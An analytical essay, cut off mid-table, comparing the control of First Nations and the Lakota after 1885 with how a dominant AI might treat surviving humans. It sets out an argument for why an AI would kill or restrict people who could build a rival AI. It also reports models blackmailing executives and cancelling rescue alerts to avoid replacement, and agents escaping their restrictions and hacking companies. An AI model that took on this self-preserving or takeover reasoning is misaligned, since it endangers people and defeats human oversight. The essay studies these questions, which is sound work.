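# Humans as a residual threat: resistance, reservations and control by a dominant AI

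## What does it mean for a people to survive without power and still be seen as a threat?

A preserved population is a people that a dominant power has left alive but without control over its own future. The dominant power is whichever side can impose terms by force. Historically this has been a state or an empire, though some writers on artificial intelligence think an AI could gain the same position over all of humanity. A dominant power may still fear the people it spares. Governments that had clearly won have gone on expecting another uprising for years, and their responses determined much of how the survivors lived, including whether they could travel, own a rifle, hold a council or, in some cases, eat.

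That fear is of a residual threat, meaning the harm a preserved population could still do to the dominant power, or that the dominant power believes it could do. Restriction lowers a residual threat by limiting movement, arms, tools, organization or knowledge. Elimination ends it by killing the population or destroying it as a group. The two can overlap, because a policy can leave every person alive and still aim to end the people as a people. In the Office of Indian Affairs' *Report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs* from the mid-1880s, the commissioner wrote that American policy had for many years been to destroy tribal relations as fast as possible. In *The Birth of the Reservation*, the anthropologist Biolsi (1995) thinks that officials in practice needed only individuals they could identify, record and predict, and that their policy sustained much of what made the Lakota distinct.

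Two episodes on the northern Plains show that a people can be subdued and still feared. Canada tightened its controls over First Nations after the North-West Resistance of 1885, an uprising led by the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. The United States sent troops against the Ghost Dance, a religious movement among the Lakota and others, and soldiers killed Lakota people at Wounded Knee in 1890.

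### Capacity, intention, belief and pretext

Calling a people a threat can mean several things, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. Capacity is the means to inflict loss, whether or not anyone plans to use them. Intention is a plan to inflict loss. Belief is what the dominant power thinks, rightly or wrongly, about the people's capacity and intention. Pretext is the use of a supposed threat to justify measures that the dominant power, or someone within it, wants for other reasons.

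Suppose an empire conquers a mountain valley and lets its people live. Forty of the valley's smiths know how to cast cannon, but none of them intends to. They have had enough of war and would like to sell ploughs. The captain of the garrison finds bronze that the villagers had hidden to make a temple bell, and he sincerely concludes that a revolt is coming. He reports this to the governor, who knows about the bell but has wanted the valley's timber for ten years. The governor forwards the report to the emperor and recommends clearing the valley.

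The villagers can change part of this. They could hand over their moulds, which would reduce their capacity, or show the captain the half-built bell tower, which might change his mind. Neither would help with the governor. The phrase "the dominant power believes" is shorthand, since the captain and the governor serve the same empire and believe different things.

*Canada's Subjugation of the Plains Cree, 1879-1885* (Tobias, 1983) compares the public statements and private letters of Edgar Dewdney, Canada's Indian Commissioner in the North-West. In 1884 several Cree leaders, including Big Bear, were trying to unite their people behind a demand for new treaties and a single Indian territory. Big Bear told officials that he did not want war. Dewdney had his assistant announce that nothing unusual was going on, while he privately warned Ottawa that the situation was very serious. The next spring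 he did the reverse, publicly counting the Cree as part of the Métis rising, though by the middle of April he was writing privately that he did not believe he faced an Indian rebellion.

Tobias concludes that the rising gave Dewdney an excuse to use troops against a political movement he already wanted to break. Dewdney's own correspondence is good evidence for this, but he was also afraid. In early April, relying on thin and often false reports, he had thought an uprising was under way, and he continued to worry that the Cree might act in their own cause. The danger he named in public, armed rebellion, was a pretext, but he did fear a united people that Ottawa could not govern. Keith Smith makes a similar point in *Living with Treaties* about limits on movement, which officials had wanted for a decade before the events of 1885 gave them a justification.

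### Reserves, agents and rations

To understand this, readers need to know roughly how the two governments ran the land where they had confined these peoples, called reserves in Canada and reservations in the United States.

Canada made the first seven of its "numbered treaties" between 1871 and 1877, covering the southern lands from Lake Superior to the Rocky Mountains. It wanted land and a route for the railway it had promised to British Columbia. By Smith's account, First Nations wanted to protect their territories and independence, and understood the agreements as peace treaties; much of what the two sides agreed orally is missing from the written texts. According to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*, many First Nations welcomed the idea of a treaty because they worried about their safety among so many settlers and hoped for help in turning to farming as the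 bison declined.

They also had some bargaining power. Tobias traces the start of the whole process to pressure from the Saulteaux and the Ojibwa, who had turned settlers back or demanded rent from them. Ottawa at first offered only reserves and a small yearly payment. The ability to make trouble led to better terms in this case, since Ottawa added livestock and farm tools for the Ojibwa only after they had refused twice. Those goods then became a standard part of later treaties.

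The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie ended a war between the United States and the Lakota leader Red Cloud and set the boundaries of the Great Sioux Reservation. According to Salem Press's summary, it also protected Lakota hunting grounds and the Black Hills from settlers. But in February 1877, after a new war had broken out, the U.S. Congress ratified an agreement that took the Black Hills and ended Lakota hunting rights outside a smaller reservation. JURIST's *Congress ratified Manypenny Agreement on the Black Hills* (2010) records that the Lakota still argue the government obtained this agreement by coercion tied to starvation.

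The system in both countries depended on hunger. The buffalo disappeared from the Canadian prairies in 1879, and by 1885 the Lakota too depended on government food. People who had fed themselves by moving from place to place now lived on fixed tracts, where they could farm only badly, if at all, and wait for supplies. On Canadian reserves they had only a right to occupy the land, which the Crown owned. After the mid-1880s, officials more strictly enforced a rule that residents needed a permit to sell or even give away what they grew.

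The official in charge was the Indian agent. The South Dakota State Historical Society describes early American agents as something like diplomats, who kept the peace and persuaded Indigenous nations to give up land. By the 1880s an agent on a Lakota reservation paid and commanded his own police force and handed out the rations. The people under him were legally wards, roughly like children under a guardian. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), a case about a killing on a California reservation, the U.S. Supreme Court called the tribes "wards of the nation", dependent on the United States largely for their daily food. The justices reasoned that the tribes' weakness, which they admitted was largely the result of federal dealings with them, gave the government a duty to protect them and therefore the power to govern them. They added that this power was also necessary for the safety of the people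 living nearby, so the same opinion treated the tribes as both helpless and a danger to their neighbours.

Rations did much of the daily work of control. Under the 1877 agreement the United States owed each Lakota a ration of a pound and a half of beef, half a pound of flour and half a pound of corn, plus coffee, sugar and beans, until the Lakota could support themselves. This was payment for land. It came with conditions all the same: children of school age had to attend school once there was one, and people settled on farmland had to work. The Office of Indian Affairs' *Regulations of the Indian Department* (1884) turned such promises into a routine that an agent could tighten or loosen:

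- Agents gave out food for no more than a week at a time, unless the commissioner made an exception for peaceable farming communities.
- They gave it to heads of families and not to chiefs.
- Able-bodied men from eighteen to forty-five had to work for it, and anyone who refused all work got nothing.
- If an issue came late, nobody could claim what he had missed.
- A tribe that fought the United States lost its treaty payments until Congress voted new money.

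A family with only a week's food in the house cannot easily leave for a month, let alone fight for one. Collecting rations also kept people close to the agency. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Stark Reminder of How the U.S. Forced American Indians* describes a surviving ticket from Pine Ridge that probably entitled someone named Woman's Dress to collect food for nine dependents every Saturday. Giving food directly to families weakened the chiefs, who might otherwise have organized resistance around its distribution. An agent could also cut one household's beef without calling out soldiers.

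Other rules in the same book targeted the capacity to resist. Agents had to press people to trade their ponies for cattle, sheep and pigs. An agent lost his job if he let the people in his charge use cartridges for anything except killing beef. Nobody could leave the reservation without a written permit, and agents were to warn people that without one they might be treated as hostile. Under that last rule, officials could judge a person's intentions by his whereabouts, so a man visiting his cousin without a permit might be treated like a man going to war.

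Henry Teller, the Secretary of the Interior, wanted to remake the people on reservations as well as disarm them. He argued for suppressing certain dances because they were meant to stir the "warlike passions" of young men. But in the same letter, reprinted in *Courts of Indian Offenses*, he also attacked plural marriage, medicine men and the custom of giving away a family's property after a death, none of which was going to start a war. Not every restriction on a reservation was a security measure.

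Dewdney used food more openly. In the autumn of 1879 he offered rations only to people who had accepted a treaty, and he promised to recognize as chief any Cree man who could gather a hundred followers. Big Bear still refused, and almost half his band left him to eat. Cree leaders had also asked for adjoining reserves in the Cypress Hills, near the American border. By late 1881 Dewdney feared that granting them would draw in most of the Cree from further north, and that only a military campaign could then enforce Canadian law on so many people in one place. The American army had just taken horses, guns and carts from Cree who crossed the border. In 1882 the government stopped rations in the hills, and after it closed the local police post the following spring, the Cree moved north. Tobias holds Dewdney squarely responsible for using starvation, but James Daschuk, who also wrote about the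 famine, plays down Dewdney's part, as Innes points out in *Clearing the Plains of Accountability*. M.C. Cameron, a Canadian politician of the time, accused the prime minister of "reducing the Indians to submission by absolute starvation", though Martin, in *M.C. Cameron's indictment of Canada's Department of Indian Affairs, 1885-1891*, uses Cameron's speeches as a case study in the pitfalls of contemporary evidence.

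Dewdney found that hunger had limits as a means of control. When his superior in Ottawa cut rations to save money, hungry people assaulted farm instructors and broke into storehouses. On one reserve, in 1884, they surrounded police who came to make arrests, and the police could leave with their prisoners only after an official restored the rations. Dewdney concluded that starving the Cree would not make them submit, and he asked for more police and longer jail sentences. According to a University of Saskatchewan summary, late in the year he was defending the rations against Ottawa's demand for further cuts. In the terms used above, hunger strengthened people's intention to resist even as it reduced their capacity to do so.

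The officials also knew less than their rulebooks suggest. At Pine Ridge, people went through the ration census twice under invented names, or lent their babies to others in the line. Judged by later counts taken under guard, the resulting list was 70 percent too high. Biolsi argues from this that the Lakota were militarily beaten by 1885 but not yet under predictable administrative control. A government that does not know how many people it is guarding will probably overestimate or underestimate what they can do.

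### AI takeover and the people left after it

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including persuasion, engineering and military planning. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. This can happen without malice or an ordinary programming error. Developers train a modern AI by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and a system can score well in training while pursuing something other than what the scores were meant to measure. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI seizes effectively all power.

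That definition leaves open what happens to humanity. The AI might kill everyone, or it might become the dominant power and leave some or all people alive but with no say over their future. Survivors might be a residual threat, on the argument that people who had built one superintelligence could build another to rival it.

The parallel between the two situations is loose. Canada and the United States answered to voters and treasuries, employed officials who quarrelled with one another, and wanted Indigenous land for settlers. An AI might share none of these traits. It could be much better than Dewdney at judging what the people under it were able and willing to do, which would make panic less likely. It might have no public to satisfy, and so little use for a pretext, unless it relied on human helpers or had to deal with other AIs. The situations share only a basic structure, in which one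 side can dictate terms and the other is still alive and might be dangerous.

A weaker people's capacity to resist could make them less likely to be preserved, because a dominant power may prefer to be rid of a danger. It could instead leave their odds of survival unchanged but lead the dominant power to restrict them more, leaving them fewer tools and less freedom to move or meet. It could also do both. The Ojibwa treaty negotiations suggest that being able to cause trouble can also sometimes win concessions, at least while the stronger side still needs an agreement.

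## Why might a dominant AI treat surviving humans as a threat?

An AI could have reason to kill the people it had defeated even if it didn't hate them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers why an AI indifferent to humanity would not simply leave people alone. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Most of his post is about energy and raw materials, but he also argues that a humanity that had just built one superintelligence "has the potential to cough up another superintelligence, if left unchecked". In a footnote he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" People might have no chance against the first superintelligence by themselves, but a second one could be a problem for it.

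The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), observing that humans might be potential threats to such a system and were certainly physical resources. In 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, helped write MIRI's *The Problem*, which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reposted on the forum LessWrong. *The Problem* argues that people could, if nothing else, threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and that an AI that could easily eliminate all rivals for good would probably do so.

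That October, Yudkowsky gave the same reason in a podcast interview, Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), and said that people might get in a superintelligence's way with nuclear weapons or by building a rival AI. The danger of a rival AI would last longer, because a superintelligence could confiscate every missile in a week or two, but the knowledge of how to train an AI is in libraries and in people's heads.

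### Safety, materials and accident

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would have several reasons to kill people, each sufficient on its own. One of them, fear of a rival, is easy to overlook and works differently from the others.

An AI might kill people for materials or land. Living things store energy that an AI in a hurry could use. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The forecast *AI 2027* describes an AI that kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. That motive is more like the American desire for the Black Hills than fear of the Lakota.

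People might also die as a side effect of what an AI builds. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes Yudkowsky's comparison, made to the journalist Ezra Klein, to people who build a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap but have nothing against the ants. In MIRI's version, machines that build more machines give off so much heat and waste that the Earth becomes uninhabitable within months. Soares adds that an AI which enclosed the sun to collect its light would leave the planet to freeze.

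Two hypothetical cases help to tell these motives apart. If the survivors lived on a distant planet that the AI had no use for, it would have no reason to kill them for materials and would be unlikely to kill them by accident. They would still be dangerous if they could build a superintelligence, perhaps more so because they would be harder to watch. If they instead lived on Earth but could no longer make anything more complicated than a bicycle, the AI would have no rival to fear from them, though it might still want their farmland.

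Of these motives, only the fear of a rival depends on what people can do, so it is the only one that survivors could weaken by giving up a capability. Becoming weaker would not protect them from an AI that wanted their land.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument from rival AI has four premises:

1. People who built one superintelligence keep the ability to build another.
2. A second superintelligence could seriously harm the first.
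3. Killing people is easier than supervising them for as long as they last.
4. Nothing the AI values outweighs what it would gain by killing them.

If all four are true, an AI that plans ahead has a reason to kill the survivors, almost regardless of its goal. Soares made the underlying point on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense, when he said that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to survive even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. MIRI compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win.

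Nothing in the list concerns people's intentions. The peaceful intentions of the smiths in the conquered valley might have reassured their captain, but they would reassure an AI less, because it would also have to be confident about the intentions of the smiths' grandchildren.

Soares defends the third premise in a footnote, saying he expects killing people to be much easier than monitoring them while they try to subvert the monitoring. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt think that keeping people alive would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources.

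The fourth premise is about the AI's values. In *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Christiano, in a comment under a post by Soares, finds this overconfident. He thinks the process that forms an AI's preferences is messy, and that a mind could come to care a little about the civilization that created it in many ways. Whether caring a little is enough to protect humans depends on how much the AI has to fear from them, and therefore on the first two premises.

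### What would survive a takeover?

Soares writes of a humanity that has *just* finished building a superintelligence, and the timing matters a great deal.

A dominant AI might treat surviving humans as a threat because they could build another superintelligence unless something stopped them. If the AI gained control of armies, banks and governments over a few months without a war, most people would still go to work. The researchers who built it would be alive, the chips would be intact, and the factories that made the chips would still be operating.

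A takeover by war and plague might leave fifty million people scattered and short of food. They would have books, and perhaps a few hundred people who had once trained large models. But an advanced chip factory needs specialized suppliers in several countries, and its staff know a lot that nobody has written down. Survivors could salvage old chips and run them for some years, if they could find the electricity. After that, they would have to rebuild much of an industrial economy, which could easily take generations.

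The first premise is therefore strongest after a bloodless takeover and weakest after a very destructive one. On this argument, an AI that had already killed most of humanity would have less reason to kill the rest.

The parts of the capacity also decay at different speeds. Printed knowledge can last for centuries. Practical skill lasts about one working lifetime unless the people who have it can train others, and hardware probably fails sooner. Losing one part may be enough to end the capacity, as the Lakota found when the buffalo disappeared.

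Survivors might not have to train a rival AI themselves, however. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of its development. He was worried about states competing before any takeover, but a disk of weights that survived a takeover could save people most of the work of building an AI. They would have to choose the model carefully, since an exact copy of the ruling AI would presumably share its goals and might side with it.

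Better methods could also reduce the computing power a rival AI needs. A commenter under Soares's post notes that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain used about 20 watts, so a million minds as good as his could in principle run for about $1,000 an hour. Nobody knows how to build such minds, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that a rival will always need an enormous data centre.

Even if the premise is true of humanity as a whole, it isn't true of each person. Very few people know how to train an advanced model. An AI that only wanted to prevent a rival could detain those people, close the chip factories and leave farmers alone. The farmers' children could learn what the specialists knew, so the AI would also have to control education and tools indefinitely. The first two premises therefore give an AI a reason to stop people from building a rival, but they give it a reason to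 kill everyone only if the third premise is also true.

### How much of a head start is enough?

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people. Each week it does about two hundred years of thinking. At that speed, an AI that had been in power for two years would be twenty thousand years of thought ahead of a newcomer.

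MIRI accepts that technology would advance more slowly than an AI's thinking speed alone would suggest, because experiments take time, but it expects a fast thinker to find ways of needing fewer of them. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that forecasts of extinction treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the smarter player always wins, and neglect how long it takes to move the material for a machine civilization across the globe. Kaveh is arguing that AI will not kill everyone, but if he is right about the logistics, an AI that did seize power would take longer to build a large lead, and a rival would be dangerous to it for longer.

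A simple model shows how much the speed of growth matters. Suppose two AIs each double their power every *d* months and the first has a lead of *h* months. The first is always 2^(*h*/*d*) times as powerful as the second. With a two-year lead, the ratio is 16 if power doubles every six months and nearly 17 million if it doubles every month. A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's power could still do terrible damage, but one millions of times weaker could probably do very little.

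The model assumes that growth continues. Another commenter under Soares's post tentatively guesses that AI could take about six months to go from fully automating its own research to nearing the limits of what ordinary supercomputers can run. An AI at those limits would gain little from further years of thinking, so a newer AI could eventually match its intelligence. But the newer AI would have to do so without attracting attention, on a planet where the first AI owned the mines, power stations and robots.

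But a rival would not have to win, because the second premise requires only serious harm. If it could wreck half of the first AI's machines, it might be able to demand a share of everything else.

For an AI that plans over thousands of years, even a small danger could be worth removing. If the survivors had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of producing a rival that did serious harm, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be about 9.5 percent. But if the yearly chance halved every year as the AI's lead grew, the total over all future time would be only about 2 in 10,000. The falling risk seems closer to the case of an AI that keeps growing while it holds people back, while the constant risk fits an AI that has stopped improving or whose subjects are learning as fast as it is.

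The second premise is therefore plausible for the first months or years after a takeover but doubtful after that. Christiano reaches a similar view by a different argument. He thinks a fairly weak AI might well kill people to remove a threat, because it might have no other way to be sure they wouldn't endanger it, but that people would pose a negligible danger to a very powerful AI.

A third commenter points out that the argument also assumes a single AI is in charge. If there are several, each already has rivals, and a new one built by humans would be one more. People could still matter as allies. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI fighting an equal might need to kill people to seize their resources a few days sooner. Other commenters expect the AIs to reach a deal that excludes humanity, and one notes that the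 colonial powers fought each other constantly and still subjugated the peoples they met.

### Too weak to be worth killing?

An AI that could easily defeat all the world's armies might not bother to kill the people who were left, since they would seem to pose even less of a threat. It might instead grow far richer and stronger than they were and ignore them. MIRI accepts that a superintelligence could be "too powerful to view humans as threats", but says that people would probably die anyway as a side effect of its construction projects.

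The usual reply to the claim that surviving humans would be too weak to threaten a dominant AI is that they could still build something dangerous. Comparing them to canoes facing a navy leaves out that humans built the AI. Soares agrees that humanity by itself might be helpless against a superintelligence, so pointing out that it is helpless does not answer him. In *Kagama*, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise treated weakness and danger as compatible.

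Yudkowsky's expectations about hardware make the reply more important. In excerpts from the *Modern Wisdom* interview quoted in *foyle's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, he predicts that a superintelligence would move from human data centres to its own machines so that people could not switch it off. If it did, people would lose one of the most direct ways to hurt it, and a rival would make up more of any remaining threat.

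Surviving humans might try to build another superintelligence, but that would take equipment and time. An AI strong enough to ignore human armies would probably also be good at finding a hidden data centre, so a very powerful AI probably wouldn't have to kill people for its own safety. But an AI that had only just won might be able to release a plague and still be unable to inspect every warehouse in the world, so it could reasonably worry about what it was missing. If it expected to outgrow the danger within a year, it would have to decide whether avoiding a year of risk justified killing a few billion people, and the answer would depend on whether it cared about people at all.

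### How models behave when people are about to replace them

Nobody can observe an AI in power, but researchers have tested how existing models react when people plan to replace them. The best-known tests are in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies where they could read and send email on their own.

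In the main scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. Company emails showed that an executive was having an affair, and that he planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and install a new one with different goals. Nobody suggested blackmail, but most of the models tried it in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

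The researchers then varied the pressures on the models. Some models misbehaved when they faced replacement by a model with the same goals, and some when the company's aims had changed but nobody planned to replace them. With neither pressure, the models almost always behaved well. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Telling models not to endanger people made harmful behaviour less common but did not end it.

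One part of this is quite close to the argument from rival AI, because the replacement was a second AI with different goals and models harmed a person to keep it from taking over. However, the researchers had closed off most of the harmless ways out, and the models may have noticed. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1 percent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was in a test. The model may behave worse when it believes the stakes are real, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

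The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from accidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents escaped their restrictions inside OpenAI in May, spread onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and they systematically investigated "their own mortality". Nobody had scripted a dilemma for them, so in one respect this evidence is more persuasive than the blackmail tests. But it wasn't a test of how agents respond to being replaced, and some agents also took self-sacrificial action, which is hard to explain if each was trying to survive.

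All these systems were also in a far weaker position than an AI in power would be. People could switch them off, and in the blackmail tests a person was about to do so within hours. A dominant AI would have no such deadline, since the people it controlled might take years to build something that threatened it, and it could choose among many responses, including inspection and confiscation. A model that resorts to blackmail when it has almost no other option might be content to guard people when that is easy, or it might be more ruthless once nobody could punish it.

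Researchers disagree about how well the behaviour of today's AIs predicts that of much more capable ones. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that current AIs' helpfulness probably will not last as they become much more capable. He compared them to humans, whose taste for food served them well until technology changed what they could eat. By the same reasoning, a 2025 model's blackmail is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how relevant it is that today's models mostly seem nice. A more relevant experiment would put a model securely in charge of a simulated society, have a few of its subjects start work on a rival AI, and let the model choose between watching them, taking away their computers and killing them.

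## What did Canada do to First Nations after the fighting of 1885?

The North-West Resistance lasted about ten weeks in the spring of 1885. Métis fighters led it, and few First Nations people joined them. The historian Blair Stonechild writes in the University of Saskatchewan's *North West Resistance and First Nations* that no chief supported it. The Canadian government still hanged eight First Nations men, imprisoned two of the best-known Cree chiefs, and took guns, money and horses from people it considered disloyal. Bands it considered loyal fared better, but some of the new restrictions also applied to them.

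### Hunger and petitions

The Métis and the Cree had separate complaints. Métis families along the South Saskatchewan River wanted secure title to their farms, which the Canadian government had been slow to give them. In the summer of 1884 they brought back Louis Riel, who had led an earlier Métis resistance in Manitoba and was living in Montana. The Cree complained about Treaty 6, an 1876 agreement in which the government had promised them farm animals, tools and help in times of famine.

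The fullest account of those complaints is in *Beardy's & Okemasis Band #96 and #97 v Her Majesty the Queen* (2015), a ruling by the Specific Claims Tribunal, the Canadian body that hears First Nations' claims over broken treaties. Cree chiefs met in council at the end of July 1884, and an Indian agent wrote down eighteen grievances. The chiefs complained that some of the cows were too wild to stable and had died of cold, and that the promised medicine chests had never come. They feared that some people had so little clothing that they would freeze if they left their houses that winter. They rejected any suggestion of war, but said they would wait until the next summer for an answer and then take measures.

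Dewdney sent his assistant, Hayter Reed, to investigate. Reed accepted that the crops had been bad, but he thought extra food would reward the "ill-disposed and lazy". The local Indian agent and the police superintendent, Leif Crozier, urged a more conciliatory approach. According to Tobias, by February 1885 Dewdney was admitting that the government had broken the treaties, and he ordered the missing goods and much larger rations.

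Before the fighting began, he had also prepared for this to fail. He withheld the guns and ammunition that the Cree normally received for hunting, and he planned to arrest their leaders if the new supplies did not satisfy them. Dewdney had complained that magistrates considered only the evidence and the crime when sentencing. The prime minister, John A. Macdonald, had offered to contact the magistrates himself to make sure any leader convicted of incitement got a long sentence.

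### The fighting

On 26 March, about a hundred police and volunteers under Crozier met a larger force of Riel's men near Duck Lake, on the reserve of the Cree chiefs Beardy and Okemasis. Twelve of Crozier's men and six on the other side died. According to the reserve's oral history, one of the dead was Assiyiwin, a half-blind headman who was walking home after visiting a friend.

Four days later, Cree from several reserves went to the town of Battleford to ask for food, bringing women and children to show that they came in peace. About 500 residents had already fled into the police stockade, and the Indian agent refused to come out and talk. The Cree took food from the empty shops and houses and left. Officials reported for weeks that the town was under siege, although a police detachment and then a column of soldiers reached it without meeting anyone. Assiniboine men had meanwhile killed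 two white men nearby, a farmer and a farming instructor whom they blamed for a girl's death.

The worst violence came on 2 April at Frog Lake, where some of Big Bear's men demanded that the Indian agent, Thomas Quinn, open the storehouse. Quinn, who had physically abused some of the Cree, refused. The men killed him and eight others, including two priests. Big Bear had no part in the killings. When his warriors surrounded Fort Pitt two weeks later, he persuaded them to let the small police garrison leave and promised the civilians safety.

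Colonel William Otter, who commanded the soldiers at Battleford, was disappointed that he had seen no fighting. His commander, General Frederick Middleton, forbade him to attack the Cree, but Dewdney welcomed the idea, and on 2 May Otter attacked a Cree and Assiniboine camp near Cut Knife Hill. The people in the camp drove him off. Tobias thinks they could have destroyed his whole force but held back because they feared being pursued, as the American army had pursued the Lakota leader Sitting Bull after his people's victory at the Little Bighorn.

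Middleton himself took Batoche, Riel's capital, with about 900 men after four days of fighting. Riel surrendered on 15 May. Poundmaker, the chief on whose reserve the Battleford Cree had gathered, surrendered on 26 May, and Big Bear on 2 July.

Canada had sent about 5,000 soldiers and 500 police against perhaps 280 Métis and 250 Cree and Assiniboine. The fighting killed 38 people on the government side, 11 civilians, 33 Métis and between 10 and 17 Cree.

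The number of First Nations fighters is the least certain of these figures. One of Riel's prisoners at Duck Lake thought 150 of the men around him were First Nations, but the Specific Claims Tribunal notes that the three nearest bands had only 66 able-bodied men between them. About 17,000 people under treaty lived in the region when the government began administering it in 1877. If a quarter of them were men of fighting age, a total of 250 fighters would mean about one man in seventeen fought.

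### Was there a joint rising?

Blair Stonechild and Bill Waiser argue in *Loyal till Death* (1997) that there was no First Nations rising. Stonechild began to doubt the usual story when he asked elders about the battle at Duck Lake and, as he recalls in AMMSA's *Rewriting history*, they told him that the Indians "had nothing to do with that". According to Klippenstein's (1998) summary in *Blair Stonechild and Bill Waiser, Loyal Till Death*, the book argues that there were a few isolated acts of violence, which no leader supported and which mostly happened by accident or under Métis pressure.

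There is good evidence for much of this. The Cree had their own campaign for better treaty terms, and an alliance with Riel would have wrecked it. In November 1884 Dewdney's informant Peter Ballendine, a former fur trader, told him that leading chiefs had refused even to let Riel speak to them. Métis fighters threatened to destroy two bands near Batoche if the bands did not help them. Dewdney wrote to Macdonald in June 1885 that things had simply got out of control, and that there had been no raiding in places where settlers stayed in their homes.

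Stonechild and Waiser go too far in places. According to a review in Books in Canada, they write that no evidence at the trials showed any First Nations person fighting the government. But a police scout, whom Riel had captured and was using as a messenger, saw the Cree chief One Arrow among forty or fifty Cree who were firing on the troops at Batoche. The Tribunal also found considerable evidence that men from Beardy's reserve fought there. Klippenstein doubts that First Nations and Métis people could have been as separate as the book presents them, since most First Nations families had Métis relatives or friends. She also thinks that defending First Nations as loyal subjects takes the government's authority over them for granted. The elders she has in mind care more about the government's disloyalty to the treaties.

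Waiser defended his view before the Tribunal against Clint Evans, a historian who testified for the Crown. Waiser argued that in late 1884 Dewdney had made up an alliance between the Cree and the Métis so that he could move against the chiefs. The judge agreed with Evans that the letters did not show this. But the judge rejected Evans's argument that Beardy had sided with Riel. That argument relied heavily on Beardy's presence near the battles, but the first battle had taken place on his own reserve. The judge concluded that the government had seized on the rising to justify measures to bring the Cree under its control.

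It seems fairly clear that some First Nations men fought, for reasons of their own or under threat, and that nobody had planned a common war.

### Trials and hangings

Courts convicted 33 First Nations people of offences connected with the rising, compared with 19 Métis.

The government hanged eight First Nations men together at Battleford in November 1885, the largest mass execution in Canadian history. Six of them came from Big Bear's band and died for the killings at Frog Lake, according to *Big Bear (Mistahimaskwa)*. The other two were Assiniboine men convicted of the killings near Battleford. Stonechild writes that the defendants had no lawyer, and that the court referred to them by number to avoid pronouncing their names. Macdonald had ordered murder charges instead of treason, which led to the death sentences. The only evidence against one of the eight was that he had been present.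 The judge, Charles Rouleau, had once urged Dewdney to send the hungry Cree more food, but his house at Battleford had since burned down during the conflict.

Officials brought people from nearby reserves to watch the hangings, believing this would prevent further trouble. Macdonald said the executions "ought to convince the Red Man that the White Man governs".

Big Bear and Poundmaker faced a lesser charge, treason-felony. Several people who had been at Frog Lake and Fort Pitt testified in Big Bear's defence, but the jury took only fifteen minutes to convict him, according to *The Trial of Big Bear*. Stonechild thinks the jury convicted him because he had not deserted his band. In his sentencing speech, reproduced in Parks Canada's *Speech of Chief Big Bear (mistahi-maskwa)*, Big Bear said he had done his best to stop any wrong he saw coming, and that "the turbulent ones" had got beyond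 his control. The main evidence against Poundmaker was a letter of support for Riel. Witnesses said someone else had put Poundmaker's name on it against his will.

Poundmaker and Big Bear each got three years in prison, and neither served the full term. Poundmaker died in 1886. Big Bear's health failed in prison, and the cabinet did not want him to die there. The biography *Indian Fall* describes how officials wrote a petition for his release and had two loyal Cree chiefs, Mistawasis and Ahtahkakoop, adopt it as their own, which protected the government from criticism. Big Bear was released early in 1887 and died the following January.

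### Reed's memorandum

Reed finished a plan for the "future management of Indians" on 20 July 1885, while Big Bear was awaiting trial. A journal published the text a century later, with Dewdney's comments beside it (Reed, 1986). *The Indian Pass System in the Canadian West, 1882-1935* (Barron, 1988) traces its path through the government. Dewdney sent the plan to Lawrence Vankoughnet, the deputy head of Indian Affairs, who edited it and passed it to Macdonald, the prime minister. Macdonald endorsed the recommendations one by one, mostly with a single word or phrase.

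The table groups most of the fifteen recommendations by what they would take away. The numbering follows the summary in the University of Saskatchewan's *Northwest Resistance*.

| What people would lose | What Reed recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Punish leading rebels as severely as the law allowed (2), and convicted Métis in the same way (3); remove the chiefs and councillors of rebel bands (4); hang the leaders of the Lakota who had fought and expel the rest (8) | Courts jailed Big Bear and Poundmaker, and Dewdney deposed other chiefs. The eight men hanged were Cree and Assiniboine. |
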